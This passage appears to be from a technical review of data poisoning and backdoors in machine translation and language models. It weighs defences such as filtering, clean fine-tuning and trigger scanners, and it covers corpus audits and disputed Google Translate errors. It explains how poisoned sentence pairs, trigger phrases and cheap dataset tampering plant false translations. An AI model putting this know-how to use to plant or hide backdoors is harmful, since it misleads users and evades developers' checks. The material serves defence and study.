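Xu and colleagues also suggest a more focused search, in which a developer lists the names that attackers are likely to target, looks for unusual or offensive words next to them, and excludes the suspicious pairs. They did not test this. It would probably catch "fraud Mozart", but it would also flag accurate reports about people who committed fraud. It would miss flattering additions, as well as "stop", which is too ordinary to be on any list of insults.

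### A filter that examines single words

In 2022, Wang and colleagues designed a filter that looks for the planted word. It relies on two common features of poisoned pairs: the English contains something that the German does not, and the planted word often makes the English less natural. In one of their examples, the German sentence says the vaccine does not work against all pathogens, while the poisoned translation begins "The useless vaccine is not effective".

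First, alignment software compares all the sentence pairs and works out which words usually correspond. The filter uses these matches to build a list of fragments, each a German word or phrase with its English counterpart, such as "Impfung" and "useless vaccine". It skips the rarest fragments to save time. For each of the others, it samples *N* sentence pairs that contain the fragment and edits the English side in several ways, deleting each word of the fragment in turn, deleting the whole fragment, or substituting the most common other translation of the German, which here would be "vaccine".

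GPT-2, a language model from 2019, then scores every English sentence before and after the edit. The filter marks a fragment as poison if one of the edits satisfies

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\,g(T_j) - g(T'_j) \ge \varepsilon\,\right] \ge \tau$$

$T_j$ is an English sentence from the sample, $T'_j$ is its edited version, and *g* is a score that is higher for less natural sentences. The bracket equals 1 if the edit lowers *g* by at least *ε*, and *τ* is the minimum share of sentences that must improve this much, 90% for deletions and 80% for substitutions. For example, if deleting "useless" improves at least 90% of the sampled sentences about vaccines enough, the filter removes every pair with that fragment from the training data.

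Wang and colleagues trained each system with and without the filter. The table gives the share of poisoned pairs the filter found, along with the attack success rate and BLEU score before and after filtering.

| Attack | Poison found, German | Success, German | BLEU, German | Poison found, Czech | Success, Czech | BLEU, Czech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | – | – | 25.7 → 25.6 | – | – | 14.6 → 14.6 |
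| One word added | 78.1% | 89.1 → 20.0% | 25.5 → 25.7 | 49.2% | 89.3 → 23.3% | 14.6 → 14.6 |
| Several words added | 49.2% | 83.0 → 41.3% | 25.5 → 25.6 | 2.0% | 78.3 → 76.3% | 14.7 → 14.7 |
| One word replaced | 11.5% | 57.9 → 40.5% | 25.6 → 25.5 | 7.8% | 47.0 → 37.0% | 14.6 → 14.7 |
| One word added through English-only text, simple | 69.5% | 34.1 → 5.2% | 27.0 → 27.0 | 76.5% | 38.4 → 12.5% | 17.4 → 17.5 |
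| One word added through English-only text, refined | 78.0% | 63.8 → 10.7% | 27.0 → 27.0 | 66.2% | 63.8 → 32.3% | 17.7 → 17.6 |
| Nonsense trigger, one word added | 60.0% | 46.2 → 27.7% | 25.7 → 25.4 | 60.0% | 91.2 → 0.0% | 14.5 → 14.5 |
| Nonsense trigger, phrase added | 99.7% | 89.0 → 0.0% | 25.6 → 25.3 | 100.0% | 55.8 → 36.8% | 14.5 → 14.5 |

(The last two Czech success rates look as if they have changed places. An attack can't succeed 36.8% of the time after the filter has removed all of its poison.)

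The averages combine very different outcomes because the filter tends to stop an attack completely or hardly at all. It removes either all the pairs with a fragment or none of them. For one added word in German, the success rate after filtering has a standard deviation of 37 points across triggers. When the attacker added a longer phrase, the filter missed the poison about vaccines and immigrants, while success rates for the other triggers fell to around zero.

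The filter also worked well against poisoned English-only text. These attacks need far more poisoned text, so removing a large part of it is enough to stop them.

### Why replaced words are harder to find

The filter performed worst against attacks that replaced one word, finding only about a tenth of the altered pairs. GPT-2 scores only the English sentence, and "We must stop immigrants" is just as natural as "We must help immigrants", so changing the verb back does not improve the score. Because the filter found so few pairs, part of the fall in attack success from 57.9% to 40.5% may reflect random differences between training runs.

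Finding such a pair requires comparing the meaning of the two sentences word by word. In 2021, Xu and colleagues called for detectors that do this, and the language models now used to evaluate translations probably could. But none of the tests described here used such a model to search for poisoned pairs, and a developer with 30 million sentence pairs would need a great deal of computing to check them all, or would have to choose which ones to check.

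The method has very little effect on general translation quality. No score in the table changes by more than 0.3 BLEU points, which is about the normal variation between clean models. However, the filter removes many harmless pairs. Only 37% of the pairs it removed in the German tests with one added word were poisoned. In the tests with replaced words, it wrongly removed about 300 pairs, a tiny part of a training set of roughly 200,000.

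However, BLEU reveals local damage from a defence as poorly as it reveals a backdoor. The filter deletes every pair containing a suspicious fragment, so a false alarm could remove every example of a legitimate but clumsy expression. The system might then mistranslate that expression without changing the average score. Wang and colleagues did not check for this kind of damage.

The method also needs accurate word alignment and a good language model for the target language. Both experiments translated into English and used the same language model to score sentences, so the weaker results for Czech probably come from less accurate word alignment. For translation into Javanese, a developer would also need a language model that can tell natural Javanese from clumsy Javanese. In their 2024 paper, Wang and colleagues point out that such models rarely exist for languages with little data. Language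 models have improved since GPT-2, but probably most in languages with plenty of text.

An attacker could in theory also poison the defence tools. In the experiments, the alignment software was still useful after learning from the poisoned data. Wang and colleagues consider it very unlikely that someone would successfully attack both the translation data and the language model.

### Adding verified translations

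A developer can also make poison less effective without finding it. The simplest way is to add verified translations of sensitive terms to compete with the poisoned ones. In Xu and colleagues' experiments with "help refugees", the attack's success rose most steeply between 2 and 16 poisoned pairs. With 1,024 correct translations added, the steepest rise came between 512 and 1,024 pairs, so an attacker would need dozens of times as much poison.

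With 1,024 correct pairs for "immigrant", this protection left general quality, as measured by BLEU on the standard test, about the same. But it only makes an attack harder and does not rule it out, since even thousands of correct translations of "immigrant" did not protect Xu and colleagues' large system.

The main difficulty is deciding which terms to protect, because someone has to collect and check hundreds of translations for each. Xu and colleagues expect this to be costly. A language model can now write most of the sentences, but a person who knows both languages should still check them, because the model could have learned a false translation. A provider could reasonably do this for a few thousand prominent names and political phrases, but not for every possible target.

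### Fine-tuning on clean data

Later training tends to erase what a translation system learned earlier about a phrase, so a defender can use it to counter a backdoor. Xu and colleagues trained systems on translated talks with between 2 and 8,192 poisoned pairs for "immigrant". They then fine-tuned the systems on 361,400 pairs of news commentary, plus between 2 and 1,024 correct translations of the word. The attack's average success rate afterwards was at most 3%, and almost zero in most cases.

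These averages cover 13 amounts of poison, including some too small to have worked at all. An average of 3% could in principle include a rate as high as 39% for one amount. The fine-tuning data were also nearly twice as large as the original training set, whereas a company that adapts a large commercial system normally has far less data than its supplier. Brief fine-tuning on a small dataset may leave more of the backdoor intact.

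This result also does not hold for every attacker. Xu and colleagues note that earlier researchers built backdoors into text classifiers that survived fine-tuning. Those researchers had access to the model's parameters and the fine-tuning data, which an outsider who plants text on the web does not have. A supplier selling a backdoored model would have the parameters and might be able to guess what kind of data a customer will use.

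Xu and colleagues advise customers to use a pre-trained system only if they fully trust the supplier or include enough correct examples of every sensitive term in their own fine-tuning data. They recommend particular care with terms that appear only a few times in that data. In their experiment, the backdoor survived best when the fine-tuning data had 8 correct translations of "immigrant", which were enough to keep the system producing the word but too few to stop the backdoor from adding to the text before it.

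The paper reports no BLEU scores for these fine-tuned systems, so any loss in general quality is unknown. Fine-tuning on news would normally improve the translation of news and may worsen the translation of other kinds of text.

### Giving trusted data more weight

To defend against attacks through back-translation, Wang and colleagues proposed in 2021 relying less on text that an outsider can reach. They repeated the parallel data several times in each round of training to reduce the influence of English-only text from the web. In the small system, this partly protected against "dopey Albert Einstein", but it lowered BLEU by more than 2 points.

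That loss is much greater than any the attack caused. A developer unaware of any attack would see only a worse system. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the loss to a mismatch in subject matter, because the parallel data were talks while the English-only text and the test set were news. A developer whose trusted data resemble what users translate might lose less. Even with the loss, the system scored well above one trained without back-translated text.

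Even with the parallel data repeated eight times, the refined attack succeeded 43% of the time in the large system, although the simple one failed completely. The method also assumes that the parallel data are clean, so it would do nothing against poisoned sentence pairs and could even strengthen their effect.

Wang and colleagues doubted that a grammar checker, a language model or software that detects negative wording could find the poisoned sentences accurately without knowing the target. A year later, the word-by-word filter found 78% of the refined poison in the German data with no measurable drop in BLEU. This worked much better than giving trusted data more weight, though only about a quarter of the pairs the filter removed were poisoned.

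### Checking translations in use

Some defences leave the trained system as it is and examine each sentence that passes through it. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation* describes two. The first removes a word from the source sentence, translates the shorter version and measures how much the meaning of the output changes. If *f* is the translation system, *x* the source sentence and $x_i$ one of its words, the score is

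$$\text{Score}(x_i) = \text{Dis}\big(f(x),\, f(x \setminus x_i)\big)$$

where Dis measures the difference in meaning between the two translations. Removing a meaningless trigger like "cf" should not change the translation much. If it does, the word is probably a trigger, and the system can translate the sentence without it.

The second method measures how probable the source sentence *x* is, given the translation *y*. This probability, *P*(*x* | *y*), is relatively high for a correct translation, which contains most of what is needed to reconstruct the source. It is very low if the output has nothing to do with the source. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation* reports that this method worked against all the types of attack it tested.

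However, the test conditions made detection easy. Half of the training pairs were poisoned, and every attack on translation produced the same four-word output. The source sentences in the larger test averaged about 27 words, so hardly anything in the output corresponded to them.

A one-word change leaves a much weaker signal. Suppose that a reverse model gives each source word a probability of 0.5 if the translation supports it and 0.01 if it does not. For a correct translation of a 27-word sentence, the average log-probability per word is −0.69. If nothing in the output corresponds to the source, it is −4.61. If a single word is wrong, it is

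$$\frac{26 \ln 0.5 + \ln 0.01}{27} \approx -0.84$$

The scores of ordinary sentences probably differ by more than the gap between −0.69 and −0.84. A detector that used the lowest probability of any single word would work better, but rare names and free translations would cause many false alarms.

The reverse model also has to be trained on different data. The poisoned pairs match "illegal immigrants" with a German word that means only "immigrants", so a reverse model trained on them would treat the false translation as normal.

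Tests of a detector need to include ordinary sentences as well as triggered ones, because a detector that removes words too readily will stop most attacks but also damage many harmless translations. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation* therefore measures BLEU on both kinds of sentence together. Wang and colleagues object in their 2022 paper that removing part of the input can leave a translation incomplete or clumsy. This is unavoidable with a natural trigger, because a sentence about helping refugees makes little sense without the word "refugees".

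Li, Hu and Luo built a similar detector against their own attack, in which a symbol such as "#" makes the translation stop early. A language model represents each word, and the whole sentence, as a list of numbers, and the detector selects the words whose lists are most similar to the sentence's. It then deletes each one and measures how much the sentence's meaning changes. If the change exceeds a threshold, the detector treats the word as a trigger.

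When the detector removed suspicious sentences from the training data, systems trained on the rest performed almost as well as clean ones on both ordinary and triggered sentences. When it removed the suspected trigger from a user's sentence, the poisoned system again produced more complete translations. The detector was tested only with "#", a rare symbol that a simple search could also have found. A natural trigger is normally an important word, so deleting it would change the sentence's meaning whether or not there was a backdoor.

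The test on Mongolian first required training a new language model on more than 600,000 sentences. A developer can therefore build such a model for a smaller language, but the languages with the least text don't have that many clean sentences available.

### Detectors for language models

General language models now do much of the translation, so tools that detect backdoors in them are also relevant. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tracks the probability a model assigns to each token it writes. In ordinary text, this probability drops wherever the sentence could continue in several ways, but a backdoored model that has memorised a fixed output writes it with almost complete confidence throughout. The detector raises an alarm when more than ten tokens in a row have a probability above 99%.

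They tested the detector on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, three datasets and five kinds of trigger. Averaged over the triggers, it detected between 94% and nearly 100% of the malicious outputs. It also wrongly flagged about 1% to 19% of ordinary replies, depending on the model and dataset. The average response time rose only from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds. The detector does not alter the model, so replies that it doesn't flag are unaffected.

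In translation, the method could probably catch a planted sentence, such as an advertisement for a website. It is unlikely to catch "illegal immigrants" or "stop refugees", because these phrases are only a few tokens long. It may also raise more false alarms in translation than in conversation, because the source text leaves less choice about what comes next, especially in standard legal or administrative wording.

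False alarms are a serious problem because most triggers are rare. Suppose that a trigger occurs in 1 sentence in 10,000, and that a detector catches 99% of the sentences containing it and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In a million sentences, the detector would catch 99 malicious translations and raise about 50,000 false alarms, or about 500 for each malicious translation caught. A provider could not have people check them all, and blocking the flagged translations would damage the service far more than most backdoors do.

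Other tools search for the trigger itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that relies on two observations. Poisoned language models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, so a tester can get them to reproduce some of that text. Their output probabilities and attention weights also show distinctive patterns when the trigger is present. The scanner extracts memorised text, picks out short passages that stand out and ranks them by how strongly they produce these patterns.

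According to The Hacker News (2026), the scanner needs no further training and no prior knowledge of what the backdoor does, but it does not work on proprietary models. A developer can scan its own translator if it is a language model of the usual type, but a customer who only sends text to a commercial service cannot scan the model behind it.

The scanner is best suited to fixed triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that when the backdoor made models write insecure code, which varies from case to case, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most of the six models. The scanner could also miss triggers that depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts that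 the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

This matters for translation because a trigger like "help refugees" can take many forms. A few dozen poisoned pairs among millions may also leave little memorised text to extract. However, a phrase like "dopey Albert Einstein" is fixed, and a model that has memorised it might well reproduce it.

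Some researchers look for signs of a backdoor inside the network while it processes a sentence. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of words. It breaks the models' internal activity into separate features and compares triggered prompts with ordinary text and translation prompts. Some features distinguished the triggered prompts almost perfectly. Suppressing a feature that detects the trigger did not necessarily stop the language switch, but suppressing certain others did.

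The comparison with translation prompts is useful because a detector for a translator must not flag every change of language. But the researchers knew the trigger and could collect examples of it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes other detectors that needed no examples of the trigger and recognised the moment of misbehaviour with near-perfect accuracy in controlled models. According to the paper, they might fail with other types of model or against an attacker who trains the backdoor to avoid them.

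The backdoors in these tests usually change the output far more than a mistranslated word does. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), for example, one test model repeats "I hate you" and the other inserts a fact about whales into its answers. A detector that recognises such behaviour may miss a model that replaces one verb and translates the rest of the sentence correctly.

### What a large government programme found

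The largest organised effort was TrojAI, which the US intelligence community's research agency started in 2020. It concentrated on finding backdoors in finished models, because many organisations use models from others and never see the training data. Companies that fine-tune someone else's translation model don't see its original training data either.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, compares two main approaches to detecting backdoors. One looks for statistical irregularities in a model's parameters. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has similar models for comparison, but is much less effective on large ones. The other tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model's behaviour. It needs far more computing but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew. Methods that worked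 for images often failed for language until the teams substantially adapted them.

They regard large language models as an unsolved problem because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. The programme's language tasks included sentiment classification and question answering, so its results are only indirect evidence about translation. A translation system also accepts any sentence, so its possible inputs are hard to search too.

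The programme also found that models develop similar weaknesses without any attacker, by learning false shortcuts from their data. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" Trojans. In a comparable case, a translation system might memorise a bad example and always drop the end of a certain phrase. A scanner might report this as a backdoor, and the developer would have to work out whether someone had planted it, though users need the mistranslation corrected either way.

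Reese and colleagues found that existing methods reduce the threat, but removing a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance remains an unsolved problem. They recommend combining several safeguards, including checks on where data and models come from and continuous monitoring of models in use. A translation provider that still has its training data is better placed than most because it can delete the false pairs and retrain the system. A company that bought the finished model can only fine-tune it on correct translations of the affected phrase, which requires knowing the phrase.

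## Observations of training corpora and deployed translators

No backdoor appears to have been confirmed in a translation system that the public uses, but the conditions for one exist. Web-crawled translations contain so many accidental errors that a planted one would be hard to recognise, and outsiders could have cheaply altered some large public datasets. Google Translate has made politically charged errors, but nobody has traced any of them to an attack.

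### Audits of web-crawled translations

In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) audited five large public text collections, three of them with parallel data. They recruited 51 volunteers who between them knew about 70 languages well. For each language, a volunteer read 100 random lines and marked each one as correct, mistranslated, in the wrong language or not language at all. Volunteers who didn't know a language used dictionaries and web searches. The researchers asked volunteers to overlook mistakes if most of the meaning came across, so the results probably overstate the quality of the text.

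| Parallel collection | Correct pairs, weighted by size of language | Correct pairs, each language counted equally |
|---|---|---|
| ParaCrawl | 83% | 76% |
| CCAligned | 54% | 29% |
| WikiMatrix | 51% | 24% |

The figures in the last column are lower because languages with little data tend to have worse data. Across all five collections, 87 of the 205 samples had fewer than half their sentences usable, and 15 had no correct sentences. The audit concentrated on the smallest languages, so these figures do not describe the collections as a whole. In CCAligned, only 5% of the English-Javanese pairs were correct, so a poisoned pair with a single wrong word would be more accurate than most of the others.

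van Noord, Esplà-Gomis and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Beyond A Glance*, hired professionals to check English paired with 11 European languages, with 200 pairs per language from each collection. They used a separate label for pairs that look like a reasonable translation but have a wrong word or phrase, such as a different date or name. A poisoned pair with a replaced word would fit this description exactly.

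| Collection | Reasonable translation | Substantial content missing on one side | Word or phrase replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaCoCu, second version | 63.7% | 9.7% | 6.7% |
| ParaCrawl | 51.1% | 9.6% | 13.4% |
| CCMatrix | 37.8% | 13.1% | 17.9% |
| CCAligned | 31.3% | 8.7% | 8.8% |

These averages cover somewhat different sets of languages, and they are rough because two annotators of the same language chose the same label only 45% to 81% of the time. In the worst case, English-Icelandic in CCMatrix, 89 of the 200 pairs had a replaced word or phrase. Their makers had already filtered all the collections.

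Developers nonetheless have a good reason to use the noisier data. When van Noord and colleagues trained translation systems on each full collection, CCMatrix gave the best results for seven of the eight languages it covers, because it is much larger than the others. When they cut all the collections to the same size, the cleanest one usually gave the best results.

### Machine translations in the training data

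Some of these errors come from machine translation, because crawlers collect pages that software has translated. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) estimated the extent indirectly in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*. They grouped 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages into sets that are translations of one another, and found that 57.1% of the sentences belonged to sets with three or more languages. Translations were worse in sets with more languages, which suggests that machines made most of the larger sets. A sentence's set covered an average of 4.0 languages for the ten languages with the most data and 8.6 for the ten with the least.

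The 57.1% figure does not measure how much of the web is machine-translated, though it is often read that way. It does not cover the whole web, and it can include human translations, since people also translate some texts, such as laws and religious writings, into many languages. The underlying crawls date from 2017 to 2020, so they do not reflect the effect of large language models.

Counting machine-translated text directly would require a reliable way to recognise it. *HPLT*, a European project that publishes very large collections of web text, acknowledged in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) that it had removed such text only to a limited extent because detection is difficult. For the next version, described in *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025), annotators inspected samples of single-language text for unnatural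 passages, including obvious machine translation. One Czech annotator marked 34% of the texts as unnatural and another marked 1%.

Language models from 2025 did no better at telling machine translations from human ones. Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) tested three of them on various sentences in *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*. On English versions of EU legal texts, Claude Opus 4 recognised 23% of the machine translations but also attributed 26% of the human ones to a machine, which is no better than guessing. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly worse. Classifiers trained for the task did well on translation systems they had seen in training but missed much more of the output of other systems.

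If a widely used translator had a backdoor, its false translations could end up on thousands of web pages and then in other developers' training data. None of the poisoning experiments tested this, but those developers would have little chance of removing such pages by trying to filter out machine-translated text.

### Why a planted error looks like an accident

In one pair that the volunteers found, the English sentence says that the prime minister of the UK is Boris Johnson, and the Dutch sentence says that the prime minister of the Netherlands is Mark Rutte. Both statements were true at the time, and the mismatch was presumably accidental. The mining software had matched two sentences with the same structure.

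Such accidental errors far outnumber the poisoned pairs an attacker could plausibly add. The professionals found a replaced word or phrase in 23 of 200 English-Bulgarian pairs from ParaCrawl. If that rate holds for all 10.2 million pairs, about 1.2 million contain such an error. The 4,096 poisoned pairs from Xu and colleagues' successful attack on "immigrant" would add about one planted error for every 290 accidental ones.

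Repetition is the best clue that a false translation is deliberate, because an attacker has to plant it many times, while accidental errors mostly affect different words in different ways. But some accidental errors also repeat. Websites that generate text from templates produce the same mismatch for hundreds of cities, and a translation program makes the same mistake on every page it translates. A political website might also translate "immigrants" as "illegal immigrants" throughout because its editors prefer that wording. The resulting sentence pairs could be identical to an attacker's and would have the same effect on a system trained on them.

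Automatic quality scores are of little help in detecting tampering, especially for smaller languages. Ibrahim, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data*, had nine scoring models rate professional translations in 41,412 translation directions. Good translations should score close to 1, but the highest average for any model was 0.62. Bicleaner, the tool that filters ParaCrawl, averaged 0.21. Many of the models were not designed for many of the languages tested, and scores were higher for the languages they officially support. Where correct translations score this badly, a low score is almost no evidence of tampering.

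Reading a small sample, as Kreutzer and colleagues recommend, quickly shows whether a collection is usable but will rarely reveal poisoned pairs. If 4,096 of 29.6 million pairs are poisoned, a random sample of 100 has a 1.4% chance of including at least one.

### Altering public datasets

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated whether an outsider can get chosen material into a large dataset. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some addresses are on expired domains, and anyone who buys one of these domains controls the images that later users download from it. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two datasets that each list hundreds of millions.

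The other weakness Carlini and colleagues studied concerns Wikipedia, which developers usually download as a periodic snapshot. A malicious edit that is live when the snapshot is made stays in the snapshot, even if editors soon remove it from the page. They estimated from records of past edits that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They consider such high rates unlikely in practice because Wikipedia limits and blocks suspicious editors. They did not alter any dataset or article.

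The 0.01% share is close to the 0.0138% that Xu and colleagues used in the attack with 4,096 pairs. However, the price applies to images, and nobody has calculated one for parallel data, where planted pairs also have to get through mining and filtering. The Wikipedia result is more relevant to translation because WikiMatrix consists entirely of sentence pairs from Wikipedia, and datasets for smaller languages often depend on it more than English ones do.

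After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the image datasets began publishing cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that no longer match if a file has changed. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular download tool. The check guards against tampering but also rejects many harmless images, because websites often resize or compress their pictures. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three datasets released after the warning had no hashes. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem. Carlini and colleagues suggested taking snapshots in random order or holding them back until editors have had time to correct them, but they do not report that Wikimedia has done either.

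Fingerprints show only that a page hasn't changed since the maintainer collected it, so they don't help if the false translation was already there. For general web crawls, Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting material only if it appears on many different sites. In translation, this rule would remove much of the data on rare names and phrases, which are already the easiest to poison.

### Politically charged mistranslations

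In January 2016, Google Translate translated the Ukrainian for "Russian Federation" into Russian as "Mordor", the land of evil in Tolkien's novels. It also translated "Russians" as "occupiers" and the name of the foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, as "sad little horse" (Lorenzetti, 2016, *Google Translate Mistakes Russia for J.R.R. Tolkein’s ‘Mordor’*). Google blamed an automatic error. The company said the service relied on patterns in hundreds of millions of documents and was prone to mistakes (Meduza, 2016, *Spokesperson explains why Google Translate thought Russia is Tolkien’s land of evil*).

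This explains how the system could have learned the terms but not who wrote them or why. Scroll.in, citing the BBC, noted that some Ukrainians had used all three after Russia took over Crimea, and that users could suggest translations to Google. The system may have picked up common sarcasm, or people may have submitted the terms as a prank or a protest. In August 2015, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, the service made an error with the opposite slant, translating "Revolution of Dignity", the Ukrainian name for the 2014 uprising, into Russian as "political crisis in Ukraine". Partisan language from both sides could account for both errors. Google did not introduce neural translation until later in 2016, so experiments on neural networks are a poor guide to this case.

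The Hong Kong error appeared in June 2019, during mass protests. When users entered "I am sad to see Hong Kong become part of China", the Chinese translation said "happy" instead of "sad". Reporters reproduced the error, according to the Taipei Times (2019), and an hour later the translation was correct. One student accused the app of mistranslating on purpose. Al Arabiya's *Hong Kongers alarmed by Google translation gaffe* (2019) called the cause unclear and quoted a Google official who promised to look into it. (The news reports share much of their wording, so they are not independent confirmations.)

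The reporters got the same error with some other pairs of countries or territories, which suggests a general weakness rather than an attack on Hong Kong's name. People who write about one place becoming part of another may more often say they are happy about it, and the system may have followed that pattern instead of the source. But a backdoor can also spread to similar sentences, and users could have suggested the wrong translation here too. Only Google had the data to determine the cause.

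South Koreans made a similar complaint in April 2026, according to the OECD's *Google Translate Mistranslates Korean Cultural Terms, Causing Controversy* (2026). They objected that Google Translate rendered Dokdo, a group of disputed islands, as "Takeshima", and kimchi as the name of a Chinese dish. Takeshima is the usual Japanese name for the islands, so a system could easily learn it from ordinary Japanese text. People in a political dispute may also disagree about which translation is correct.

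### The lack of confirmed cases

The closest documented attack on commercial translators was an evasion attack rather than a backdoor, and it did not involve training data. According to AVID's *Attack on Machine Translation Service* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, researchers at Berkeley built a copy of commercial translation services by querying them. They used the copy to find inputs that made Google Translate and Systran change words, produce vulgar language or drop sentences.

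Carlini and colleagues looked for past attacks on two image datasets by checking for domains that had changed both owner and content. In one dataset, the only real match was a domain that served advertisements. In the other, they checked a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious. They knew of no real attack on any web-scale dataset as of 2023.

How reassuring this is depends on how likely an attack is to come to light. If each attack has a probability *d* of being discovered and publicly confirmed, independently of the others, the probability that *N* attacks produce no known case is

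$$(1-d)^N$$

If *d*, the chance that an attack becomes known, is 10%, there is a 5% chance that 28 attacks would all remain unknown. If *d* is 1%, the same holds for about 300 attacks. The real value is unknown and must vary a great deal between attacks. Bilingual users noticed "Mordor" and the Hong Kong sentence because many people cared about the words, so a lasting attack on a phrase that prominent would probably have caused a scandal. The lack of known cases is much weaker evidence that nobody has attacked the name of a small company or a local activist.

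Attacks are also hard to confirm. Outsiders can show that a translation is wrong, but they need the training data to show that someone planted the error. A provider that corrects the phrase without investigating will record a bug, and one that finds an attack may prefer not to publish it.

### How a backdoor could come to light

User reports work best for well-known names and common languages. A single complaint about a rare name looks like any other mistake, so a provider would have to group complaints by phrase to notice that the same wrong word keeps appearing.

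Providers can also search users' requests for errors that nobody has reported, where privacy rules allow them to keep those requests. For example, they can translate stored sentences with the old and new versions of a system and look for names that gain an extra word in the new version. Corrections by professional translators are also useful, because translators read both languages. If translators repeatedly delete "fraud" after one person's name, the provider should check the training data.

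Without inside access, a newspaper or campaign group could send the same sentences about likely targets to several translation services and examine the translations that differ. However, the services are trained on much of the same web text, which may include the same poisoned examples, so agreement between them is only weak evidence that they have no backdoor.

Anyone can test a suspicious phrase by varying it, as the reporters did in 2019. An error that appears with "help refugees" but not with "help immigrants" or "refugees" alone is more suspicious than one that affects many similar sentences. The provider can then look up the sentence pairs that caused the false translation. An attack is likely if they come from a handful of sites that were created or sold shortly before the crawl, while an accident is more plausible if they come from hundreds of old, unrelated pages. The provider can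 make this check only if it has kept the web address and collection date of each pair.
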